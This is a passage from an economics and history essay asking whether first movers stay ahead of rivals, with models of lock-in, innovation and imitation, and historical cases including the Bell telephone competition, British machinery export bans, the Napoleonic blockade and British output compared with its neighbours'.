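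Protection therefore comes from a growth rate that rises with size, and interdependence is only one thing that can cause this. A large firm may also grow faster because it spreads the cost of research over more sales, or because it learns from making more units. But large firms don't generally grow faster than small ones. David Evans and Bronwyn Hall separately found in 1987 that smaller American manufacturers grew somewhat faster than larger ones. That would put *p* for a typical firm at or slightly below 1, where size gives no protection. Incumbents that are protected this way presumably owe it to something particular about their markets.

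### Separate networks and shared ones

The hyperbolic model has two networks whose members help only their own side, but Hanson's sentence in *Outside View of Singularity* was about competitors who depend on each other. A small change to the model covers both cases.

Suppose that a member of the other network is worth a fraction *c* of a member of one's own. The incumbent's growth rate per unit becomes *k*(*x* + *cy*), and the newcomer's becomes *k*′(*y* + *cx*). With the newcomer again at 1 percent of the incumbent's size, the efficiency it needs falls quickly as *c* rises:

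| *c* | Relative efficiency the newcomer needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 |

When *c* is 1, the newcomer benefits from the incumbent's members as much as the incumbent does. Total growth is still hyperbolic, but any advantage in efficiency is enough to win, as it is among independent growers. Evidence about total growth therefore can't show on its own whether incumbents are protected. Halley (2026), in *Hyper-exponential growth in an epidemic model*, points out that the growth rate of the human population rose for most of history, but if that happened because people everywhere contributed to a common stock of ideas, large countries got no special protection from it.

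When each partner can grow only with the other's help, neither disappears. Suppose the incumbent, of size *x*, grows at a rate *ky* per unit, and the newcomer, of size *y*, grows at *k*′*x* per unit. The smaller partner then grows faster because it has more help available for each of its members, and their shares settle where *ky* = *k*′*x*. If the ratio of *k*′ to *k* is 5 to 4, the newcomer settles at 56 percent of the total and the incumbent at 44 percent.

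This is the closest formal match to Hanson's claim, but it supports only part of it. Mutual need keeps the incumbent from going extinct, but its share still falls from 99 percent to 44 percent. The size of the drop depends on how efficient the newcomer is relative to the incumbent. A newcomer 100 times as efficient would end up with 99 percent.

### How technologies get locked in

Economists reached similar conclusions by asking why buyers stay with a technology when a better one exists. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) analysed a market in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), sets out the steps of the analysis.

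Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses whichever technology offers the higher payoff at that moment and keeps it. Half the buyers, whom Arthur calls R-agents, naturally prefer A. The other half, the S-agents, prefer B. Their payoffs also depend on how many people have already chosen each technology, *n*A and *n*B. Illustrative payoffs might be as follows.

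| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-agent | 10 + 0.1*n*A | 8 + 0.1*n*B |
| S-agent | 8 + 0.1*n*A | 10 + 0.1*n*B |

At first, everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead over B goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running score of coin tosses. But once A leads by more than 20, its larger following outweighs an S-agent's preference for B, and everyone chooses A from then on. The reverse happens if B leads by more than 20. One of them must eventually win, and from an even start each has the same chance. An early lead of 10 for A, which could arise purely by luck, raises its chance to about 74 percent.

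If A later has 1,000 users and B has none, A offers even S-agents a payoff of 108. They would still choose A if an improvement raised B's basic value to them from 10 to 100. A small subsidy for B wouldn't change anyone's choice either. Arthur called this state lock-in, meaning that users keep an established technology because others use it or make complements for it.

The result depends on returns continuing to rise with adoption. If adoption makes each technology more expensive, as happens with hydroelectric power once the best dam sites are taken, buyers switch to whichever is behind and the two share the market. They may also share it if the benefits of adoption level off. If, in the example, only the first 100 users add to the payoff, A's users add at most 10 points, and a version of B with a basic value of 19 would win over the S-agents even if A had a million users.

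Arthur also assumed that nobody owns the technologies. An owner could sell B at a loss until it had enough users, or pay people to switch. In the model, all users of the obsolete technology replace it with A or B when their equipment wears out. The model therefore explains how a technology becomes entrenched, but assumes without explaining that an older one has just lost its whole market.

The benefits Arthur describes come mainly from experience, as producers improve a design that many people use. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro had studied a more direct benefit in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), the network effect, which makes a product more valuable to each user as others join. The *path dependence* entry in EH.net's encyclopedia of economic history uses railways as an example, because a track gauge is more useful to a railway when more of its connecting lines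 use it.

In Katz and Shapiro's model, buyers pay for a product's basic quality plus the value of the network they expect it to have. A firm can therefore fail because everyone expects it to and no one buys from it, even if its product is as good as its rival's.

Compatibility changes this because buyers of either product benefit from both networks. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society as a whole, while small or little-known firms tend to want it. In the growth model, incumbents try to keep *c* low and newcomers try to raise it.

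### Bell and the independent telephone companies

The American telephone industry was a large-scale test of these ideas. The Bell companies had a monopoly until their main patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Thousands of independent companies then entered the business, and Bell refused to connect them to its lines. A telephone is of little use without other people to call, so one would expect Bell's 17-year head start to have made it nearly unbeatable.

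*Historical Perspectives on Competition and Interconnection Between Local Exchange Companies* (Gabel and Weiman, 1998) reports that Bell had lost almost half of the American market to independent companies by 1907, measured by number of telephones. Bell's average price for local service fell from over $70 in 1894 to about $31 in 1910. The number of telephones per person grew by almost 24 percent a year between 1894 and 1907, compared with less than 10 percent in the previous decade.

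Bell's share of U.S. telephones halved between 1895 and 1908, but its own number of telephones grew about twelvefold. It had roughly 250,000 in 1895. At the start of 1908, the country had 6.1 million, half of them Bell's, according to Purple Motes' *early U.S. telephone competition*.

Many of the independents began in places where Bell had no network. In 1895, Bell had exchanges in all 72 cities with more than 50,000 people, but in only 37 percent of towns with between 2,500 and 10,000 people and 3 percent of smaller incorporated places (Mueller, 1994, *Universal Service in Telephone History*). The independents built exchanges in these small towns and joined them with short lines. *Universal Service* (Mueller, 1997) describes four towns in West Virginia, each 10 to 15 miles from the next, where Bell had exchanges but the independents attracted subscribers by connecting more of the surrounding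 places, and the local Bell manager confessed to "a feeling of discouragement".

The independents also did well in some cities where Bell was established. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, a new company grew from 400 subscribers in mid-1896 to 2,300 by the end of 1897, which was 1,000 more than Bell had. But low prices could attract subscribers without being profitable. A company in Detroit quickly signed up 5,000 people at half Bell's rates but failed in 1900.

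Calling records from Bell's exchange in Buffalo help explain why the size of Bell's network gave it so little protection. In one month in about 1891, the typical subscriber called fewer than 30 different numbers, or 1.6 percent of those on the exchange. Only 8 percent called 100 or more. A rival that signed up a person's grocer, doctor and relatives could therefore offer most of what that person wanted. Many businesses with customers on both networks rented two telephones. Of the 220 cities where competing exchanges opened between 1895 and 1897, 86 percent still had both after five years.

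Size was even a handicap in some respects. With manual switchboards, the cost per subscriber rose as an exchange grew, because operators had to be able to connect every line to every other.

Both sides understood that interconnection would make them share their advantages with rivals. In 1907 a lawyer for a Bell company in Missouri and Kansas gave the example of a rival whose subscribers could call 1,000 people, while his company's could call 6,000. If the law forced the two to connect, everyone could call 7,000. The value of access to the rival's exchange would rise sevenfold at no cost to the rival, while the value of access to his company's would rise by only a sixth. Many independents also opposed compulsory connection, because they had their own advantage in small towns and did not want to share it with Bell.

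Bell changed its approach after 1907 under Theodore Vail, the president of its parent company, AT&T. It bought some independents and licensed many others to connect to its network if they met its standards. Bell and these licensed companies had 63 percent of telephones in 1907 and 85 percent in 1914, although Bell's own telephones made up only 55 percent. Each independent that joined made Bell's network larger and left the remaining independents with fewer people to connect to.

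Cybertelecom's *AT&T's Kingsbury Commitment and the end of telephone competition* (2017) places the turning point in December 1913, when AT&T settled a dispute with the federal government by agreeing to let independents use its long-distance lines and to stop buying competitors. But competition had already weakened by then, and consolidation soon resumed. Mueller's *The Telephone War* attributes Bell's eventual victory to near-universal connections within about 100 miles rather than to its long-distance lines or lower costs.

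Gabel and Weiman add that interconnection ended much of the rivalry, because companies that shared subscribers no longer needed a bigger network than their rival's. They also allow that the industry may simply have been maturing. The easiest towns to enter already had telephones, and rapid expansion had strained Bell's finances and reduced the independents' competitive advantage. Bell was also buying its rivals, so it is hard to tell how much of its recovery was due to network effects.

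In this episode, as in the growth model, connections favoured whoever had the larger network, but only within the area where people wanted to make calls. Bell was the largest telephone company in the country but had no network in most small towns.

### When a new technology needs new complements

A technology can also depend on products that other companies make. Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor studied this dependence in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (2016), using the history of lithography equipment. These machines print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers by shining light through a patterned plate (the mask) onto a light-sensitive coating (the resist). A new generation of machine may therefore be useless until other companies have developed suitable masks and resists.

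Adner and Kapoor examined ten transitions between generations of machines from 1972 to 2009. For each, they asked whether the new machine depended on improvements in other parts of the system, and whether such improvements could also extend the life of the old machine. New machines replaced old ones fastest when they could use what already existed and the old ones had little room to improve. Replacement was slowest when the new machine depended on improvements that had yet to be made and the old one kept getting better in the meantime.

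Chipmakers' experience with 157-nanometre light illustrates the slow case. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns, so the industry planned to move from 193 nanometres to 157. This required new masks and resists, as well as lenses made from calcium fluoride crystals, which were hard to produce without defects. Engineers then found that putting water between the lens and the wafer let them print finer patterns with the old wavelength. Intel dropped its plans for 157 nanometres in 2003, and the technology never went into mass production.

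In this industry, dependence on others slowed new generations of technology, but most eventually replaced the old ones. Ten transitions in a single industry are a small sample, and Adner and Kapoor measured the market shares of technologies rather than of companies. The same company can sell both generations, so an old machine's survival doesn't necessarily protect its maker.

### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

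The most famous supposed case of lock-in is the layout of the English typewriter keyboard. In Arthur's account, Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 so that his machine's typebars would jam less often. Remington manufactured the machine, typists learned the layout, employers bought machines to suit the typists, and other manufacturers adopted it. In 1932 August Dvorak designed a layout for speed, but few people ever used it.

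Paul David made the case famous among economists with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He argued that typists and machines depended on each other, because typists wanted to learn the layout most offices had and offices wanted the one most typists knew. Retraining people also cost more than altering machines. He cited US Navy experiments as evidence that the world had settled on an inferior layout. In those experiments, Dvorak's keyboard repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

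Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy's study had not compared similar groups of typists fairly, and that Dvorak, then a naval officer, had probably been involved. In a more careful government study in 1956, ten typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard while ten others got extra practice on QWERTY, and the QWERTY group improved more. Later ergonomic research put Dvorak's advantage at a few percent. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that QWERTY had faced many rival keyboards in the 1880s and 1890s, so it had not won merely for lack of alternatives.

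Arthur repeated a report that Dvorak's keyboard was 35 percent faster than QWERTY. If that were true, any large office could have retrained its typists and recovered the cost quickly, and its failure to do so would be strong evidence of lock-in. But if the advantage is a few percent, most typists would be sensible to keep the layout they know, and QWERTY's survival shows only that an established standard can outlast a slightly better one.

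Anyone can now change a keyboard's layout in software, so a typist no longer has to find an employer with the right machine. Hardly anyone switches still, which suggests that the gain is too small to justify weeks of slower typing.

### How newcomers get past an established network

The easiest way for a rival to beat an interdependent group is to join it. Chemists have a version of this problem in hypercycles, groups of molecules that help copy one another. A parasite is a molecule that receives this help but gives none in return. Szostak and colleagues describe an argument that parasites are harmless because the cooperating molecules grow faster, but also list parasites among the theory's known problems. In simulations in *Mathematical Model of Evolution of Non-Degenerate Replicator Systems* (2026), a parasite destroyed a hypercycle of five molecules and took over completely. When the hypercycle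 first had time to evolve extra links among its members, it survived and the parasite died out.

A compatible newcomer in business isn't necessarily a parasite, since it usually pays for what it uses. Because Sun used Unix and standard parts, it didn't have to attract its own suppliers before it could challenge Apollo. Incumbents usually defend themselves by refusing access, as Bell did. This works only if the newcomer can't find enough customers elsewhere, and in 1894 Bell's rivals could find them in most small American towns.

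A newcomer can also overcome the incumbent's network by being much better. In Arthur's model, its advantage in basic quality has to exceed the extra value each user gets from the incumbent's larger network. That extra value can be small if the benefits of more users level off early. Under hyperbolic growth, a newcomer needs a hundredfold advantage at 1 percent of the incumbent's size, but only a fivefold one at 20 percent.

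In the last case, interdependence favors the newcomer instead of the incumbent. If a newcomer's members help one another much more effectively than the incumbent's do, the newcomer may grow hyperbolically while the incumbent grows only exponentially. *Field theory of molecular cooperators* (2015) notes that a hypercycle can overtake ordinary self-copying molecules in this way. Suppose the incumbent has 100 units and grows at a steady 4 percent a year, while a newcomer with one unit also starts at 4 percent but its growth rate rises in proportion to its size. If nothing limits its growth, the newcomer overtakes the incumbent in just under 25 years. Some forecasts about countries with advanced AI rely on this kind of growth.

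This route is fragile for a very small group, because growth takes time to speed up and losses begin at once. The simulations in *Cooperative ligation breaks sequence symmetry and stabilizes early molecular replication* (2018) repeatedly diluted a mixture of molecules, and a hypercycle outgrew the dilution only if it started above a certain concentration. If every unit in the example above also had a 5 percent chance of being lost each year, the newcomer would shrink from the start, even with no incumbent.

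## How trade and copying spread a newcomer's gains

In his 2016 conversation with Open Philanthropy, Hanson argued that the first farmers and industrialists gained a significant but not decisive advantage because others copied them and traded with them. He added that most innovations help only within one industry. For example, Google's software gave it a large advantage over its competitors but a small one relative to the world economy.

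This account leaves open how much of the gain the others keep. It also depends on trade encouraging copying, which the history of Britain's neighbours only partly supports.

### A model of innovation and imitation

Krugman (1979), in *A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income*, divided the world into a leader that invents goods and followers that copy them. At any moment, there are *N* new goods that only the leader can make. The followers eventually learn to make each one and take over its production because their wages are lower, and it becomes one of the *O* old goods.

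Suppose the total number of goods grows at a rate *i*, and each year the followers learn to make a fraction *m* of the new goods. The number of old goods then rises by *mN* a year, so its growth rate is *mN*/*O*. If old goods grow more slowly than the total, new goods accumulate and the followers have more to copy, which speeds up the growth of old goods. The mix stops changing when old goods grow at the same rate as the total:

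*mN*/*O* = *i*, so *N*/*O* = *i*/*m*

The ratio of new goods to old ones equals the innovation rate divided by the imitation rate. If the number of goods grows by 10 percent a year and the followers copy 2.5 percent of the new ones each year, there are four new goods for every old one. The leader is then the only producer of a new good for 40 years on average.

Wages follow from this ratio. Every good takes the same amount of labour, so its price depends only on the wages of the people who make it. Let *w* be the leader's wage divided by the followers' wage, and let σ be the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers switch to cheaper goods. Buyers want *w*^(−σ) times as much of each new good as of each old one. The leader divides its workforce, *L*, among *N* goods, and the followers divide theirs, *F*, among *O* goods. Supply matches demand when

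(*L*/*N*) ÷ (*F*/*O*) = *w*^(−σ)

Solving for the relative wage gives

*w* = [(*N*/*O*) × (*F*/*L*)]^(1/σ)

The leader's workers earn more when there are many new goods to make and few people who can make them.

If a leader has one-ninth as many workers as the followers, the elasticity is 2 and there are four new goods for every old one, the leader's relative wage is the square root of 4 × 9, or 6. The leader then earns 6 units for every 9 the followers earn, which gives it 40 percent of world income with 10 percent of the world's workers. With 400 new goods for every old one, the relative wage is 60 and the leader's share of world income is 60/69, or 87 percent. The ratio of new goods to old would rise this much if innovation were a hundred times faster or copying a hundred times slower.

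The elasticity matters a great deal, because a high one means that buyers readily settle for old goods.

| New goods per old good | Leader's relative wage (elasticity 2) | Leader's income share (elasticity 2) | Leader's relative wage (elasticity 5) | Leader's income share (elasticity 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 40% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 40 | 19 | 68% | 3.2 | 27% |
| 400 | 60 | 87% | 5.1 | 36% |

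The followers can grow richer even as their share of world income falls. With an elasticity of 2 and four new goods per old one, they are about 1.7 times as well off as they would be with the old goods alone. With 400 new goods per old one, they are 7.7 times as well off, although their share has fallen from 60 to 13 percent. Much of this gain comes from Krugman's assumption that people value variety for its own sake.

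In the model, trade would make the followers richer even if they stopped copying, because they could exchange their old goods for an ever wider range of new ones. But their share of income would dwindle towards zero as the leader's approached 100 percent. Copying prevents this, though it doesn't set any particular limit on the leader's share, which can settle at 40 percent or 87 percent depending on how fast the leader innovates. If the leader stopped inventing, the followers would catch up and the leader's wage advantage would disappear.

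Krugman left out several things that could change these results. The follower countries in his model never invent anything, and the leader doesn't innovate faster as it gets richer. He also took the rate of copying as given, whereas a real leader can try to slow it down, as Britain tried to do for more than a century.

### Britain's bans on emigration and machinery

Parliament banned the export of machines for knitting stockings in the 1690s, and in 1718 it outlawed recruiting skilled workers for foreign manufacturers. In the 1770s and 1780s it banned exports of the new textile machinery, along with many metalworking tools and equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather. Some of these laws were a response to John Holker, according to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*. Holker came from near Manchester but spent decades working for the French government, collecting samples of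 English tools and persuading experienced workmen to move to France.

In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) studied the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated Britain's bans on artisan emigration and machinery exports. He found that officials showed great ingenuity, but that the policy grew more contradictory and harder to enforce. Parliament lifted the emigration ban in 1824 and the machinery ban in 1843.

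Parliamentary debates recorded in Hansard show many of the difficulties in enforcing the ban on exporting certain machines. The MP Joseph Hume reported in 1825 that customs officers often couldn't tell a prohibited machine from a permitted one. Exporters also shipped machines in pieces. If officers seized some of the pieces, the owners could buy them back for almost nothing, because nobody else had any use for them, and then export them after all.

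By 1841, smuggling machinery was an ordinary business with known prices. Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery* records the machine-makers' claim that smugglers charged 10 to 25 percent of the value of small machines and 40 to 50 percent for bulky ones. Smuggling out everything needed for a cotton mill added about 25 percent to its cost. One man exported 500 spiral cutters for finishing woollen cloth by declaring them as chaff cutters, which are farm tools. The machine-makers wanted Parliament to repeal the ban on exporting machinery, so they had reason to stress its failures. But customs officials had been telling Parliament much the same since 1824.

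The law also let people export the means of making the machines whose export it banned. Emerson Tennent, the MP for Belfast, compared this policy to giving foreigners the tree and refusing them the fruit. Manufacturers abroad could freely hire British mechanics and buy British "tools". That term covered some of the most advanced machines in the country, because these machines made other machines rather than goods for sale. One was Dyer's card-making machine, which made the wire brushes that straighten cotton fibres before spinning. It cut, bent and inserted wires 300 times a minute, and one boy could look after two or three of these machines.

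According to Hansard, William Gladstone, who ran the Board of Trade in 1843, estimated that machines made abroad cost 20 to 30 percent more than equally good British ones. If Parliament lifted the ban on exporting machinery, foreign buyers would save only 5 to 10 percent by buying British machines, because they would still have to pay for transport and import duties. Machinery accounted for at most 5 percent of the value of the goods it produced, so by these figures the ban raised the cost of foreign goods by at most half a percent.

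Gladstone was arguing for repeal, and other evidence suggests a larger effect. Tennent described a linen mill in Ghent that had cost £8 per spindle (the part of a spinning machine that twists and winds one thread), while a better one in Belfast would have cost £5 or less. Some foreign manufacturers were willing to pay 50 to 75 percent above the British price for smuggled machines, which they would hardly have done if local machines had been nearly as good.

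The ban also gave foreign machine-makers customers who might otherwise have bought from Britain. Belgian machinery exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, although Gladstone acknowledged that 1838 was a year of unusual speculation. When Britain relaxed the ban on cotton machinery, manufacturers in Zurich reportedly stopped making their own because they couldn't compete with Lancashire. They still planned to order flax machinery from France and Belgium if Britain kept withholding it.

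### How quickly the new methods crossed the Channel

The first copies usually appeared within about twenty years. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, and by 1784 a German merchant was running an imitation near Düsseldorf, also called Cromford. Several mechanics were building similar machines in France by 1785. Samuel Crompton invented the spinning mule in Britain in 1779, and around 1800 Lieven Bauwens set up mules in Ghent, in what is now Belgium, using parts he had smuggled out of Britain.

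Steam engines spread sooner. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 reached Liège by the early 1720s. James Watt's more efficient engine entered commercial use in 1776, and one was pumping water in Paris by 1781. German engineers built their own version by 1785. Britain opened the Stockton and Darlington railway in 1825, locomotives were running near Saint-Étienne in France by the early 1830s, and Belgium and Germany opened their first steam railways in 1835.

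Widespread use took much longer. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018), a study of the French cotton industry, reports that in 1790 France had an estimated 900 spinning jennies, hand-powered machines that spin many threads at once, while Britain had about 18,000. The two countries' cotton industries had been remarkably similar in the mid-eighteenth century.

The French government had tried hard to catch up. It sent out industrial spies, subsidised machine-builders and paid the wages of at least 100 foreign workers. Private manufacturers recruited even more actively. One of them, François Bernard Boyer-Fonfrède, hired twelve engineers from Britain to build a six-storey mill in Toulouse that employed more than 500 people. When they had finished, a firm in Aix hired three of the engineers and another in the Gironde hired a fourth.

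French manufacturers kept hiring these people because drawings and machines were often little use without them. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* notes the same demand for experienced engineers in many countries. The ban on emigration may therefore have slowed copying, though it couldn't prevent it. British manufacturers were confident that their experience would protect them. In 1786 Joseph Smith and Robert Peel wrote that even if foreigners obtained their machines, "I should not fear the competition".

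Factories also had to learn how to organise the work. *Technology adoption and productivity growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2024) uses French plant records to show that productivity in mechanised spinning was at first low and varied widely between mills, which the paper attributes to trial and error in reorganising production. A country can therefore copy a machine long before it can use it as well as the inventors do.

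France remained behind Britain in cotton for decades. Pseudoerasmus (2016), in the blog post *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, quotes figures showing that in the late 1850s a French cotton spinner produced about 40 percent as much as a British one, or roughly what a British spinner had produced around 1830. French yarn and cloth cost about 25 percent more than British, although French wages were more than a third lower.

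### The Napoleonic blockade

In the early 1800s, machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as in London. French spinners blamed British competition for holding them back, and some asked the government to ban English cloth. Napoleon did ban British goods in 1806, but mainly to damage Britain's economy. Réka Juhász used this blockade to test whether French spinners did better with less trade.

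The blockade covered the whole French Empire but shielded some regions much more than others. Britain's navy dominated the Mediterranean, and from 1808 a revolt in Spain opened another route into France. In northern Europe, where Napoleon was stronger, smugglers had to work from the island of Heligoland or from Gothenburg in Sweden, and they often couldn't land their goods. Northern France had been close to Britain by sea, but British goods now reached it by long detours. The routes to southern France, which had always been farther away, changed less.

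Juhász measured the change for each department, the French unit of local government. She used a shipping newspaper to find which ports British ships visited, then calculated the cheapest route from London before and during the wars. Transport was much cheaper by sea than by land, so she counted a kilometre at sea as 0.15 kilometres on land. By this measure, the average department's distance from London rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. It rose most in the north-west and least in the south-east.

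She then compared the number of mechanical spindles in each department in 1803 and 1812. Departments that became more remote from Britain added more spindles. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the increase in distance adds about as many spindles as the average department had in 1812. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, spindles were most concentrated in the south before the blockade, so the north was not simply building on an existing lead.

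The effect lasted long after the wars. According to a 2015 draft of the study, each extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of the blockade led to about three extra in 1840 and five or six in 1887. Departments with more spinning also had higher industrial output per person until about 1860, but not later. Juhász reported in an earlier version that France and Belgium, both inside the blockade during the wars, still had larger cotton-spinning industries in 1850 than the continental countries that had not had this protection.

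Cheap British yarn helped French weavers but left French spinners with few customers and little chance to learn by doing. When the yarn became more expensive, more people learned to spin by machine, so copying seems to have sped up when trade became harder. This fits poorly with Hanson's account, in which the need to trade helps an innovator's methods to spread. Krugman's model doesn't capture the effect either, because its rate of copying doesn't depend on trade.

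Swiss and Belgian machine-makers did well when Britain withheld its machines and lost business when Britain sold them. But those sales would have helped Swiss spinners, who needed good machines more than a local machine industry. Imports of a product discourage people from learning to make it, but help those who use it to make something else. A leader that wants to slow copying may do better to sell finished goods cheaply than to withhold them, as long as it doesn't also sell the equipment for making them.

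Even during the blockade, French spinners relied on what they had learned from British machines and engineers before the wars. Without that knowledge, protection might only have left them with expensive yarn. They could also sell across a large empire. Their position was very different from that of a small, isolated group that tries to make everything itself.

The study also can't show that France as a whole gained, because it compares departments, and some of the growth in the north may have come at the expense of the south. Weavers also paid more for yarn throughout the blockade. France kept tariffs on British cotton goods after 1815, so the survival of its mills doesn't prove they could have competed without protection. French cotton exports grew considerably, which suggests that some firms could, but productivity figures for the 1850s show that most of the industry was still well behind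 Britain's.

### Written technical knowledge

Many countries traded with Britain in the nineteenth century without learning to make what it made. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) argue in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* that people needed technical knowledge written in a language they could read. Economists call such written knowledge "codified", as opposed to skills that people pick up only through practice.

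Juhász and colleagues found that countries and colonies with access to codified technical knowledge became relatively better at the industries that stood to gain most from British technology. They did not find this pattern elsewhere.

Japan is the main test for Juhász and colleagues, because its government set out after 1868 to make vast amounts of technical knowledge available in Japanese. They found that Japan's comparative advantage did not shift towards the industries that could use this knowledge until the government had made it available. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that productivity in those industries did not begin to grow faster than in others until Japanese readers had as much technical literature as Germans had had in 1870. Japan had opened its ports in 1859, so several years of trade had not been enough to bring about these changes.

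The Japanese government was also reforming schools, law and much else at the time, and any of these reforms could have helped industry. Comparing industries makes such explanations less likely, since a general reform shouldn't especially favour the industries that had the most to learn from Western manuals. The comparison doesn't rule them out, because the government may have supported the same industries in other ways.

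These findings better fit another part of Hanson's account. In the 2016 conversation, he attributed the Industrial Revolution mainly to new ways for experts to communicate, such as scientific societies, rather than to inventions like the steam engine. Methods that experts discuss in print are also easier for foreigners to learn. Boyer-Fonfrède had to bring in engineers to teach his workers, whereas a translated manual could reach every workshop in Japan.

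But even a good manual doesn't replace practice. France had drawings of British machines and some British engineers to explain them, yet its spinners took decades to approach British productivity. Written knowledge probably helped people start copying more than it helped them match the productivity of those they copied.

### How much Britain gained on its neighbours

If copying within Western Europe worked as Hanson supposed, Britain should have pulled ahead for a while and then lost much of its lead. The table compares Britain's output with its neighbours', using Angus Maddison's 2003 estimates. *List of regions by past GDP (PPP) per capita* gives the same figures for output per head in Belgium, France and Germany. The figures for Western Europe include Britain, and those for Britain include Ireland.

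| | 1500 | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British output per head ÷ Belgian | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| British output per head ÷ French | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| British output per head ÷ German | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| British output per head ÷ Western European | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Britain's share of Western European output | 6% | 13% | 23% | 27% | 25% |
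| Britain's share of world output | 1.1% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 9.0% | 8.2% |

Figures for output per head support Hanson's claim fairly well. In 1820 the average person in Britain produced about 42 percent more than the average Western European. Britain's lead grew to 63 percent by 1870, then fell to 42 percent by 1913. Belgium, which industrialised early, was already catching up by 1870, while France and Germany caught up mostly after that.

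Britain's share of output fits the claim less well if measured from 1700. But its share of Western Europe's population rose from about 10 to 16 percent between 1700 and 1820, which accounts for most of the rise in its share of output over that period. Industry may have helped Britain support more people, but much of this population growth came before factories were common.

*British Economic Growth and Development* describes how other countries emulated British industrialisation and grew faster than Britain after 1870 as they caught up. But Germany and the United States overtook Britain mainly because their services became more productive and workers left farming, rather than because their manufacturers gained on British rivals. Part of the convergence in the table would therefore have occurred even if Britain had kept its lead in manufacturing.

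Researchers continuing Maddison's work through the Maddison Project have since revised some of these estimates. The project's current release, from 2023, draws on newer research into British output up to 1870, German output up to 1850 and French output up to 1800, according to Our World in Data's *Gross domestic product (GDP)* (2024).

Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024) explains that the revised Maddison estimates have American output per head overtaking Britain's in about 1880, rather than in the early twentieth century. By 1907–09, they put it 26 percent above Britain's. The country that gained most clearly on Britain was therefore outside Western Europe, so counting only Britain's European neighbours understates how far British methods had spread.

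In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the AI researcher Tom Davidson writes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. This gain looks far bigger than the one Hanson describes, but the two are compatible because Hanson compared Britain with Western Europe and Davidson compares it with the world. The size of the gain also depends on the dates chosen. In Maddison's estimates, an eightfold rise requires starting in 1500, when Britain had 1.1 percent of world output, and ending in 1870, when it had 9 percent. Britain's share had already grown by a factor of 2.6 before 1700, long before industrialisation, and it then tripled by 1870. Between 1820 and 1913, it rose by a factor of only 1.6.

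Davidson uses the figure to suggest how much a country that leads in AI might gain. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, or one unit for every three produced elsewhere. Forethought explains in a note to the article that multiplying US output by eight makes the ratio 8 to 3, a US share of about 72 percent. Multiplying it by three, for the rise since 1700, would give the US half of world output, and multiplying it by 1.6, for the rise since 1820, would give about 35 percent.

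Trade doesn't always protect the leader's partners. India and China also traded with Britain as it gained on the world as a whole, and they lost much of their share of world output. A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* raised a similar objection to the idea that suppliers of labour and materials will capture most of the gains from AI. The reader pointed out that in 1500 most of the world's workers and raw materials were outside Europe, and several European countries were competing for them. If that idea were right, the suppliers should have been able to bargain for most of the profits, but Europeans kept much of the gain.

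## Who was displaced when farming and industry spread

Hanson argues that first movers gain less with each transition, relying on a few ancestry figures in *History of Transition Inequality* (2008). At the time, geneticists had hardly begun to sequence whole genomes from prehistoric skeletons. They have since sequenced thousands, and the arrival of farmers turns out to have changed the population of most of Europe far more than he thought.

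### Hanson's figures

| Transition | First movers | What Hanson thought they gained |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | At most a few thousand people, after several population crashes | Later waves out of Africa "almost completely" displaced earlier ones |
| Farming | Farmers moving into Europe, Africa and Bali | 20–50% of the later population |
| Industry | Western Europeans of 1500 | Less than a 2.5-fold increase in relative number of descendants |

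Hanson also gave an older example, the first multicellular organisms, whose small founding lineage came to dominate life's metabolism. A reader objected that multicellular organisms dominate only the tiny fraction of life that people find interesting to look at. Hanson's human example has held up better. Geneticists discovered in 2010 that people outside Africa have roughly 2 percent Neanderthal ancestry, so the earlier inhabitants of Eurasia left descendants but contributed very little to the ancestry of people alive today.

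The industrial figure of 2.5 contains a small arithmetic error. Hanson put Western Europe's share of world population in 1500 at 18 percent, and thought it unlikely that more than half of people today descend from those Western Europeans. Dividing 50 by 18 gives a limit of 2.8. Maddison's population estimates give Western Europe only about 13 percent in 1500, which would raise the limit to 3.8.

The guess of half matters more, and it is much too high as a share of ancestry. Western Europe, the Americas, Australia and New Zealand now have about 1.5 billion people, or 18 percent of the world's population, and many of them have mostly African, Asian or indigenous American ancestors. Western Europeans have therefore increased their share of the world's ancestry by a factor of at most 1.4 since 1500, and perhaps not at all. Their gain was larger in 1913, when the same regions had about a quarter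 of the world's people, but populations elsewhere have grown faster since. Counting everyone with at least one Western European ancestor would give a larger figure, but the same person could then count towards several continents.

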